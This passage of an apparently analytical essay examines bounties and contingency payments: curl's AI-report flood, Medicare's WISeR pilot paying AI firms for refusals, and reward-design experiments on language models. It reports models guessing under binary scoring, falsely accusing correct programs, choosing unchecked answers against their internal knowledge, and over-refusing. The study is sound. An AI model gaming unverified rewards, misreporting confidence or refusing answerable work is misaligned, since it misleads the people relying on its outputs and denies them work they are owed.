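Stenberg attributed the improvement to better tools rather than to the end of the bounty. When someone asked what curl had changed, he replied, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". AI models had become much better at finding real flaws, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they had seen the same trend.

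Better tools probably don't explain all of it. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, a platform whose clients pay for reports of flaws, more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, and that most were false or poor. The people who sent them had access to the same AI models as the people writing to curl. Most likely, better tools improved the good reports to curl and the lack of payment kept many of the bad ones away, but Bugcrowd's clients and curl differ in too many ways to be sure.

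Curl's maintainers then began receiving too many correct reports. By mid-2026 they were getting more than one a day, and they accepted none in July so that they could rest. Later that year, the number of vulnerabilities they had confirmed in 2026 reached 81, as many as the bounty had paid for in its first six years.

Many of the new findings involved combinations of settings that hardly anyone would use, so fixing them protected few people. Finders still wanted public credit, which gave them a reason to report trivial flaws even after curl stopped paying. One finder spent months trying to get an official vulnerability number for a flaw that curl considered harmless, and the organization that oversees the numbers refused in June.

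### Deposits, reputation scores and closed doors

Among other programs' responses to the flood, deposits are the closest to a reversal penalty. Code4rena's *Bounties* requires 25 USDC, a digital token worth about $25, with each report and returns it unless the report is invalid or spam. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* gives $100 as an example amount and names AI-generated reports as a target. But at Cantina, senders don't lose the deposit over an ordinary rejected finding, which spares people who make honest mistakes and weakens the deterrent.

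If a program keeps the deposit for every invalid report, and writing one takes no effort, sending it pays when the chance of being right exceeds the deposit divided by the deposit plus the reward:

| Reward | Break-even chance, $25 deposit | Break-even chance, $100 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| $10,000 | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| $50,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% |

The deposit would have to equal the reward to make senders wait until they are at least 50 percent sure. Few honest researchers would risk $50,000 on a program's judgment of their work. Small deposits can still stop people from sending hundreds of reports at random, and they may help more than the table implies because paying one is a nuisance.

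Ethereum, a blockchain network, makes senders destroy some cryptocurrency before each report, with no refunds. This adds the same cost to good and bad reports, so it discourages bulk submissions but doesn't reward accuracy as a returnable deposit does.

Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl but rejected it as hostile for an open project. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one.

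Reputation requirements cost senders no money but make reporting harder for newcomers. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, received more than 30 reports in about a month around the end of 2025. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set a minimum score based on a sender's past reports. From February 19, people with no score couldn't use the reporting form and had to contact the security team through a chat service. This stops senders from getting around the requirement by opening a new account, but capable first-time researchers have to use the chat service too.

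Other programs stopped paying. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its rewards in April 2026 because it was receiving a large number of poor AI-written reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI* and Computing. Node.js stopped because it lost its funding, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Its rewards came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, and that fund had paused.

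That fund had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80 percent of it for finding flaws and 20 percent for fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne said the balance had to change because AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws and projects couldn't fix them as quickly. Medicare's audit fee had a similar gap.

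GitHub has kept its bug bounty despite a sharp rise in submissions. Unlike curl, GitHub belongs to a large company that can pay people to read the submissions.

### Why some bounties survived

The ability to pay for checking largely explains which bounties lasted. The SEC can afford to read thousands of useless tips because it pays awards only in cases that bring more than $1 million in penalties. Curl earned nothing from a valid report, so each additional report, good or bad, took time it couldn't replace.

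The timing of payment matters too. Hanoi paid as soon as someone handed over a tail, before anyone could know whether the city had fewer rats. The SEC and IRS pay after they have collected the money, by which time the target has had a chance to contest the claim.

Parrillo also points out that most modern private enforcers, unlike the old customs officers, don't hold public office, and that the strongest powers of investigation stay with salaried officials. This lets the government present itself as disinterested even when the person who brought the case is not. The arrangement may protect voluntary compliance better than a moiety did, though nobody seems to have tested it.

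Customs moieties lasted 85 years, but a bounty's survival does not prove that it produces accurate claims. Whistleblower programs publish what they recover, but they have no equivalent of Medicare's accuracy rate. A company may settle a weak False Claims Act suit because fighting it would cost more. If that happens often, the recovery figures include money that the government was never owed.

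## AI companies paid for the Medicare spending they avert

Medicare now pays technology companies a share of the spending they avert, whereas recovery auditors and most whistleblowers earn a share of money that has been paid back. These payments are part of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a six-year pilot that began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, one company uses AI to help review selected services, and it earns money only when it refuses a request or bill and Medicare doesn't end up paying.

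### From request to refusal

CMS picked services that it thinks may be fraudulent, wasteful or of little value to patients, according to its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). The first year covers 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. WEDI (2025), a health data association, lists the companies as Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

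A doctor can ask the company for approval before treating a patient, a step called prior authorization. The company should normally answer within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient. It either approves the request or issues a non-affirmation, a decision that the service doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules. Software can help with either decision, but a clinician must review every non-affirmation before the company sends it. After a non-affirmation, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty.

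A doctor can also skip the request, treat the patient and send the bill. Medicare's regional claims contractor then holds the bill while the company reviews the medical record. The doctor doesn't have to wait for permission, but may not get paid for the treatment.

### The formula

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for each refused request:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

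The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently spent when it paid for that service in that area, excluding the patient's share. It includes most other items billed for the same day. The discount is the share of bills for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. It is meant to keep companies from earning money on refusals that would have happened anyway. The quality multiplier depends on a score for measures such as accuracy and speed.

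For a service with a $10,000 benchmark and a 5 percent discount, the company earns:

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 85 to 100 | 100% | $2,375.00 |
| 60 to 84 | 95% | $2,256.25 |
| Below 60 | 90% | $2,137.50 |

Even the lowest payment is well above the $1,250 that a recovery auditor on a 12.5 percent fee would earn on the same amount. A company earns nothing for an approval, so it loses money on each request it correctly approves.

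The benchmark is only a rough measure of what Medicare saves, because nobody knows what the doctor would have billed and the formula doesn't subtract the cost of any care the patient gets instead. If a patient who can't have a $10,000 nerve stimulator gets $4,000 of other treatment, Medicare saves $6,000 before it pays the company, but the company still earns $2,375. Shi found this kind of substitution when hospitals moved patients from inpatient stays to cheaper observation stays.

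The formula also leaves out some savings. If doctors stop requesting a doubtful procedure because they expect a refusal, Medicare saves money, but the company earns nothing because it has no request to refuse. Recovery auditors weren't paid for this kind of deterrence either, though it accounted for most of the savings in Shi's study.

### When a refusal earns nothing

A company loses its payment for refusing a request if the doctor resubmits it within 120 days of the first decision and the company then approves it. Resubmitting is easier for doctors than a formal appeal, and the rule should cancel many payments for refusals caused by missing paperwork. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter ends before calculating what it owes, but it can advance half of the expected amount.

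If a doctor resubmits a denied request within 120 days and gets it approved, the company's payment is cancelled. After 120 days, CMS treats the request as new, so the company can keep its share of "averted" spending on a procedure that Medicare goes on to pay for.

CMS also takes back the payment if someone wins an appeal, but the formula adds no reversal penalty. A doctor can't appeal a non-affirmation directly. They have to provide the service, send a bill that the claims contractor will deny, and appeal that denial. Few doctors are likely to do this with a $10,000 procedure, so appeals probably catch only a small share of wrong refusals.

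In CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the agency argues that the rules for resubmission encourage companies to decide correctly the first time. A company gets only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits, and it bears the cost of every review. (The guide's 120-day rule seems to allow a second payment if a new request fails, which is hard to square with this.)

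The cost of extra reviews deters wrongful refusals, but mainly for cheap services. Suppose software can approve a request for almost nothing and each clinician review costs $50. (Both figures are invented.) Wrongly refusing a request costs the company $50, plus another $50 if the doctor resubmits. If 70 percent of doctors resubmit and win, a wrong refusal of the $10,000 service still earns about $628 on average, while approving it earns nothing. The refusal stops being profitable only if about 96 percent of doctors resubmit and win. For a service with a $400 benchmark, 31 percent is enough.

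From July 2026, companies had to exempt from review doctors who had made at least 10 requests in an assessment period and had at least 90 percent of them approved. Companies may set a lower bar. The exemption lasts at least a year, during which the company can check no more than 10 of the doctor's cases.

The exemption spares careful doctors a lot of work, but the company's decisions determine who qualifies. A doctor with 10 requests still qualifies after one refusal but not after two. When the services are expensive, the company has a financial reason to keep reviewing a doctor whose requests it occasionally refuses, though it may be glad to stop when they are cheap.

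### CMS's defense

CMS's main safeguards are the clinician's review, regular audits of the companies' decisions, and the quality score. The review is most useful if clinicians feel free to overrule the software, but they work for the company that profits from the refusal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them.

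The quality score is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a company with a score above 85 earns $10 million in a quarter. If it refuses more requests to raise its earnings to $12 million, and its score falls below 60 as a result, it still receives $10.8 million after the multiplier is applied. The multiplier also has no effect on a company whose score falls from 100 to 85.

CMS has stronger tools outside the formula. It can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot. For a company hoping for five more years of work, the threat of removal could matter far more than a 10 percent cut. How much it matters depends on whether CMS finds wrong refusals and acts on them.

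The agency also has a reasonable case for prior authorization itself. In its request for applications, it cites five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections. Medicare spent $51 million on them in the last six months of 2019, before it required prior authorization, and $35 million in the same months of 2023, after it introduced the requirement. An evaluation of a similar program for scheduled ambulance rides found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

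Those results don't support the new way of paying reviewers, because Medicare's claims contractors, which normally handle such requests, earn no share of what they refuse. If the contractors reduced spending without harming patients, that is a reason to use prior authorization and perhaps also to doubt that reviewers need a commission.

### The first three months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot and published about 1,000 pages in September. Two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, had refused more requests than it approved.

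That rate is high compared with the 34 percent of records in which recovery auditors, who also choose suspicious bills, found errors in fiscal 2022. But a refusal under WISeR can mean that a form was incomplete, which the doctor can fix and resubmit. If the 20,000 includes repeated refusals of the same request, it overstates the number of patients affected. The total doesn't measure how many refusals were wrong or how many patients went without the service.

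The evidence of delays is clearer. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Ohio providers described patients waiting in tears from pain, and one provider reported waiting more than six weeks for Medicare to assign a request its tracking number. In Washington, 16 hospitals told their state association in April that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Hospitals have an interest in ending the reviews, but CMS also found serious delays. *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), an alert from the law firm Parker Poe, reports that CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour deadline.

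EFF released over 800 more pages on October 27, according to Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. They include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes them:

| Company | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
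|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said they didn't affect clinical reviews |
| Virtix | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
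| Innovaccer | Online portal still not working after a month's extension | None in the release |

Only the letter to Virtix concerns the pattern of refusals, where the payment formula's effect would be most directly visible. The other letters mostly describe companies that weren't ready.

### Bad incentives or a bad launch?

CMS pays companies for refusals, not for requests left waiting, so the company that left a request unanswered for 83 days could not claim a payment for it during that time. A rushed launch is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the backlog. The payment formula may still have contributed, since a company that earns nothing from approvals has little financial reason to hire people to speed them up.

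About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software wasn't finished and that it would approve every request until it was. Under that plan, it would earn nothing from prior authorization, which is also hard to explain by greed alone. Any approval figures from Ohio in those months would therefore be poor evidence of how the formula affects decisions, and would make the pilot as a whole look more lenient. Yet Ohio providers were still complaining about long waits in March, so the plan to approve everything didn't guarantee quick answers.

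The refusal rates are harder to interpret because CMS chose services in which it suspected waste, so an honest reviewer with no financial stake might also refuse many requests. To judge the companies, CMS would need independent reviewers to check a random sample of their approvals and refusals. It would also need to follow patients whose doctors gave up after a refusal, since no resubmission or appeal would reveal a mistake in those cases.

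No outcome evaluation is available yet. The resubmission window for the first quarter closed only on July 28, 2026, and the window for the fourth quarter stays open until April 29, 2027. In June, Democrats asked CMS for more data on the pilot (Olsen 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

A careful comparison with other states would still leave the effect of the pay uncertain, because WISeR introduced prior authorization, AI tools and private companies at the same time as the 25 percent share. Every company is paid under the same formula, and each state has only one company, so a difference between Texas and Ohio could come from the company, the doctors or the patients. Shi faced the same limit with recovery auditors. CMS could isolate the effect of the pay by paying some companies a flat fee per review and keeping everything else the same.

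### GAO and Congress

Four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. GAO's legal decision, *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), concluded in May that CMS should have. GAO found that the department's notice announcing WISeR was a rule, not just guidance as the department had argued, because it effectively moved decisions on the selected services from the claims contractors to the companies.

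GAO also reasoned that the companies' technology and pay could change which bills Medicare approves, but it didn't find that they had. The law required GAO to consider a rule's possible effects before they occur, and GAO said the pilot's actual effects on coverage decisions were unclear.

Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains that the finding made a faster procedure available for repealing the rule. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The vote followed party lines, according to Olsen (2026) in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

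Republicans have also opposed the pilot. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee voted unanimously to ban spending on WISeR or any other model that would add prior authorization to traditional Medicare, according to Fierce Healthcare's *House Appropriations Committee takes aim at CMS' WISeR pilot*. The spending bill with the ban then stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running.

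That law expires on December 11, 2026. On December 3, Senate leaders were still negotiating another stopgap, which they hoped to combine with the annual defense and farm bills (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). WISeR was still operating, and Congress could use the new bill to cut off its funding. If it doesn't, Democrats can try again after they take control of both chambers on January 3, though President Trump, whose administration created the pilot, could veto a repeal.

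CMS has considered expanding it. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport as possible additions. For services that urgent, a patient may not have time to wait for a resubmission, let alone an appeal.

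## Experiments on AI models scored on one side only

Researchers can isolate the effect of a scoring rule by training copies of one AI model on the same tasks and changing only the rule. Medicare's pilot doesn't allow that comparison, because other things changed along with the 25 percent share. Most of the AI experiments use quiz questions and short programs rather than bills, but the usual way of scoring a quiz resembles a contingency fee, because a right answer earns a point and a wrong one carries no penalty.

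### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of scoring helps explain why language models confidently state falsehoods, or hallucinate. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that admits it doesn't know has no chance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong.

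They don't blame scoring for all hallucinations. Some facts appear too rarely in the training text for a model to learn them, so errors begin before anyone scores the model. Scoring matters later, when developers try to remove the errors but choose models by accuracy.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
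|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The o4-mini model scored two points higher on accuracy, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The models differ in too many ways for this to show what caused the guessing, but it does show that accuracy scores can hide a large difference in the number of wrong answers.

### A penalty that makes declining worthwhile

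Kalai and colleagues propose charging for wrong answers and stating the charge in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, the penalty must therefore be

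L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60 percent sure loses 0.6.

This is the same as the reversal penalty for an auditor when filing is free and every wrong claim is reversed. An appeals system misses more errors than an answer key, which catches nearly all of them. If graders caught only 28 percent of wrong answers, the figure used earlier for hospital appeals, a 75 percent threshold would require a penalty of about 13.3 points instead of 3.

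A 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how four leading models of late 2025 responded to stated penalties. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. With no penalty stated, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 percent of questions to about 14 percent. It also cut accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer competing on accuracy would have had a reason to leave it out.

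When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the safeguard chose the better of the two answers instead of declining. Stating the rule helped even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough, because they overestimated their chances of being right. A penalty can screen out weak claims only if the agent can tell which ones are weak.

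### Training with a price on wrong answers

Stating a penalty in the question doesn't change the model itself, but training can change its default behavior. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on factual questions. Their method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

They compared two rewards. The first gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. It charged for errors, but it charged just as much for declining, so a guess could only help. The second gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the results for the larger model, Llama 3.1, when it could consult retrieved documents:

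| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Declining costs as much as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Declining costs nothing | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the first reward, the second gave up 3.7 percentage points of right answers and avoided 20.1 points of wrong ones.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining to answer. At −0.5, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the model's confidence is above 25 percent, and at +0.5 that threshold rises to 75 percent.

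| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that paying for declining makes the model too cautious. That is true if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. But if it does three times as much harm, the most cautious of the three models is the best.

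The model's behavior also roughly matched the arithmetic. When the reward for declining rose from 0 to 0.5, the model gave 6.1 points fewer right answers and 3.6 points fewer wrong ones. About 63 percent of the answers it dropped were therefore right, within the 50 to 75 percent range where the higher reward had just made declining worthwhile. This is only a rough check, because it compares separate training runs. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the size of this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

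A fixed penalty trains a model on a single assumption about how harmful errors are. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the +1, 0, −1 reward sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50 percent, however hard the questions are. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), adapting such a model to a use where errors do more or less harm generally means retraining it or choosing another model.

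### When the penalty silences the model

A more cautious model can also give fewer right answers. When the smaller model in Wei and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5, worked without retrieved documents, its wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 percent on average across four tests, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7 to 18.6 percent. On the hardest test, its right answers fell by more than half, from 7.9 to 3.6 percent.

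*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse failure. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard questions, penalizing errors but not declining to answer. Within ten training steps, the model had almost stopped answering. On 500 easy questions it hadn't trained on, its median probability of answering fell from 100 percent to less than 1 percent. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time.

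The hard questions caused the collapse. Each wrong answer made the model less likely to answer, and because it used much the same internal signal to decide whether to answer any question, it answered fewer easy ones too. Once it had nearly stopped answering, it produced almost no right answers for training to reinforce. The usual safeguard, a term that pulls a model back toward its original behavior, weakened at the same time. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

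A developer could easily miss this because the reward curve rises as the model goes silent. The average reward climbs from below zero, when the model answers everything and loses points, to zero, when it answers nothing. In a single run with a larger model of 7 billion parameters, the silence lasted roughly 6,000 steps before the model recovered.

This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' results. The collapse can happen only if answering everything loses points on average. They used a penalty of only 1, and their Llama model already got slightly more questions right than wrong when it had retrieved documents.

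Training may apply a different penalty from the one a developer sets, because many developers rescale rewards within each group of sampled answers. Che and colleagues show that when a model rarely answers, this rescaling turns any penalty into a penalty of 1. A penalty of 4.5 should stop the model from answering when its confidence is below about 82 percent, but after rescaling, training would push it to answer whenever its confidence is above 50 percent. Counties similarly changed the incentives for police when they cut police budgets to offset seizure income.

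Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar limit on grade-school math problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was right about 70 percent of the time when it answered. It kept answering when the penalty was about 3, but ended up answering at most 3 percent of problems when the penalty was about 9. An agent that knew its odds of being right on each problem would still have answered the ones it was nearly certain of.

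One possible fix is to adjust the reward during training, as *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does for models that search for information. It first measures how often the model can answer each question, then lowers the reward for declining to answer if the model declines too often and raises it if the model declines too rarely.

### Asking for a confidence figure instead

Che and colleagues prefer to make the model answer every question during training and report how confident it is. Users can then ignore answers with confidence below a threshold they choose, so the model doesn't need retraining if errors become more or less serious.

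Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way. If the model reports a confidence of q, between 0 and 1, its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. At 90 percent confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10 percent confidence, a wrong answer scores only −0.01.

If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. The average reward is then p², so an answer more likely to be right earns more on average. That depends on including a point for being right. If the reward covered only the accuracy of the confidence figure, the model could get full marks by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting zero confidence.

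The results below are for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on questions that require combining facts from several passages. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Training reward | Right, trained task | Calibration error | Right, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
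| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training for honest confidence lowered accuracy on the trained task by less than one percentage point. On the other tests, the calibration error was much lower than before, at 0.21, but that is still large for anyone relying on the stated confidence.

Damani and colleagues also tested a variant with a worse side effect, in which they showed a model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it on math. It became the best calibrated of their math models, but on other subjects it got only 43.8 percent right, compared with 52.5 percent for a model trained only on right answers. They suspect the examples made it lose some of what it had learned earlier.

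### Models that look for faults

A model that searches programs for bugs is closer to an auditor, because it can report a bug in a program that has none. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small models to judge short Python programs, half of which contained a bug. If a model called a program correct, it received a fixed reward and nobody checked the answer. If it called the program buggy, it had to supply an input to show the failure. It received a larger reward if a test confirmed the failure and nothing otherwise.

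The audit equivalent would be a small flat fee for every bill the auditor clears and a larger one for every proven overpayment. The important number is the average payment for trying to prove a real bug, divided by the payment for saying "correct". When the ratio was 0.95, the models learned to call almost everything correct and identified at most 3 percent of the buggy programs. When it was 3, they accused far too many:

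| | Qwen2.5-Coder | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs called buggy before training | 20% | 26% |
| After training at a ratio of 2 | 21% | 22% |
| After training at a ratio of 3 | 55% | 48% |
| Buggy programs called buggy at a ratio of 3 | 93% | 87% |

False accusations rose even though they never earned anything. A model that could identify a correct program would always have done better to label it correct. But training on the buggy programs made the models more likely to label any program buggy, and at the higher ratio this effect outweighed what they learned from the correct programs.

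Simple arithmetic points to the same limit. Half the programs are buggy, so a model that can't tell which ones and accuses them all is paid for about half its accusations. If a true accusation pays twice as much as saying "correct" (a ratio of 2), accusing every program earns the same as calling every program correct. At a ratio of 3, it earns 50 percent more. Withholding payment for false accusations is therefore not enough if true ones pay very well. A fee refund has the same weakness.

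Bottman and Oblomkov also trained the Qwen model on buggy programs alone. After 30 steps, it called every correct program buggy, although it had recognized 80 percent of them as correct before the training. This was a single run, but it is a clear reason to avoid training a fault-finder only on cases that contain faults.

Larger systems competed under a stricter rule in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, teams built fully autonomous systems to find and repair security flaws in real C and Java software. AIxCC's scoring guide (2025) includes an accuracy multiplier, which reduced a team's score for inaccurate submissions. Because the penalty was a multiplier, it took more points from a team with many valid findings than from a team with few. The bug benchmark GBQA, by contrast, deducts nothing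 for false reports.

The contest also gave competitors a reason to check one another. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), written by one of the finalists, explains that a team could prove a flaw by supplying an input that triggered it, and that a repair submitted with proof earned far more than one without. Teams could also use these inputs to show that a rival's repair didn't work, which lowered the rival's accuracy.

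Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that their systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that DARPA had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA says the winning team was best at finding and repairing flaws and had the highest rate of accurate submissions.

The winner showed that a system can find many flaws without filing careless reports, but it is unclear how much the multiplier helped because every finalist competed under the same rule. DARPA also knew where it had planted the flaws and could test whether a program failed on a given input. An auditor lacks these advantages and has no comparable test to settle whether a patient needed to be in the hospital.

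### Habits that spread to other tasks

An agent trained under a one-sided reward might also overclaim in work the reward never covered. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that overconfidence spreads in this way. Rewarding the model only for right answers raised its calibration error on the six other tests from 0.40 to 0.46, while its accuracy there hardly changed. The effect is modest and concerns overconfidence rather than deliberate cheating.

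Excess caution can spread much further. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it had failed 256 times in a row. The original model had solved 83 percent of a set of grade-school math problems. The retrained model solved 2.4 percent and declined 91.3 percent. The version trained with their +1, 0, −1 reward solved 84.6 percent and declined 2.7 percent, so it had apparently learned something closer to judging its own chances than a habit of refusing.

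### From points to dollars

These experiments awarded points for answers and verdicts, not for money recovered or saved. They are good evidence that changing only the scoring rule can make the same model guess, decline or accuse. The exact penalties are less likely to carry over to today's leading systems. The training studies used far smaller models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at judging their own chances of being right.

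The stakes also differed, because Wei and colleagues penalized every wrong answer equally. A fixed penalty would do little to stop an agent paid a share of recoveries from making large, weak claims. Medicare's accuracy bonus has the same weakness.

The biggest difference between the quiz experiments and recovering money is how errors are found. In the quizzes, an answer key caught wrong answers whether or not anyone complained, so a model couldn't gain by learning which errors would go unnoticed. An agent that recovers money could gain this way if its reward counted every uncontested claim as a success. It would only have to learn that claims of a certain size against small clinics tend to go uncontested, even if it couldn't identify which claims were wrong.

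Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments come closest to testing this, because one of the two verdicts went unchecked. When that verdict earned a higher average reward, training moved the models toward it. Bottman and Oblomkov repeated the experiment with logic puzzles and examined the models' internal activity afterward. Models that had learned to give the unchecked answer still represented the difference between true and false cases, although their answers no longer reflected it.

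## How to write the reward for an AI agent that recovers value

Suppose a supermarket chain trains an AI agent to review its suppliers' invoices and claim back overcharges. A batch has 1,000 invoices, of which 50 overcharge the chain by $1,000 each, so suppliers owe it $50,000. The agent can't tell exactly which 50, but it can sort the invoices into three groups:

| Invoices | Chance that each is an overcharge | Overcharges | Correct invoices |
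|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 36 | 4 |
| 60 | 20% | 12 | 48 |
| 900 | about 0.2% | 2 | 898 |

Every claim is for $1,000. Suppliers contest 40 percent of wrong claims and always win, and they never overturn a valid one.

The numbers are invented, but British supermarkets have long hired consultants to do this job. The Groceries Code Adjudicator is the UK regulator that oversees how large supermarkets treat suppliers. Its *Best practice statement* reports that almost all of these consultants work for a contingency fee, and that some suppliers pay invalid claims because they can't afford a dispute or fear losing the supermarket's business.

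### Putting a price on wrong claims

If the reward is the money the chain keeps, a valid claim scores $1,000. A wrong claim scores $600 on average, because 60 percent of wrong claims stand. Leaving an invoice alone scores nothing, so the agent claims on all 1,000 invoices. Its score is then about $620,000, though suppliers owed only $50,000 of that. An agent that claimed on just the first group would score $38,400.

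The chain first has to decide what value to put on a wrong claim. Suppose it chooses −$1,500, whether or not the supplier contests the claim. A claim is then worth making only if it has more than a 60 percent chance of being valid. On average, claims in the first group are worth $750 each, while those in the second lose $1,000 each.

The chain can't simply score each reversed claim at −$1,500, because it learns about only 40 percent of the wrong ones. The $600 average gain from wrong claims that stand would exactly cancel the $600 average loss from those that suppliers reverse. Any claim with some chance of being valid would still be worth filing. To make a wrong claim average −$1,500, the charge for a reversal has to satisfy

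0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × charge = −$1,500,

which gives $5,250.

| Charge for each reversal | Average score of a wrong claim | Claims the agent files | Metric reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $600 | 1,000 | $620,000 |
| $1,500 | $0 | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| $5,250 | −$1,500 | 40 | $30,000 |

The middle row is the most misleading. The metric shows exactly what suppliers owed, yet the chain has taken another $570,000 from them.

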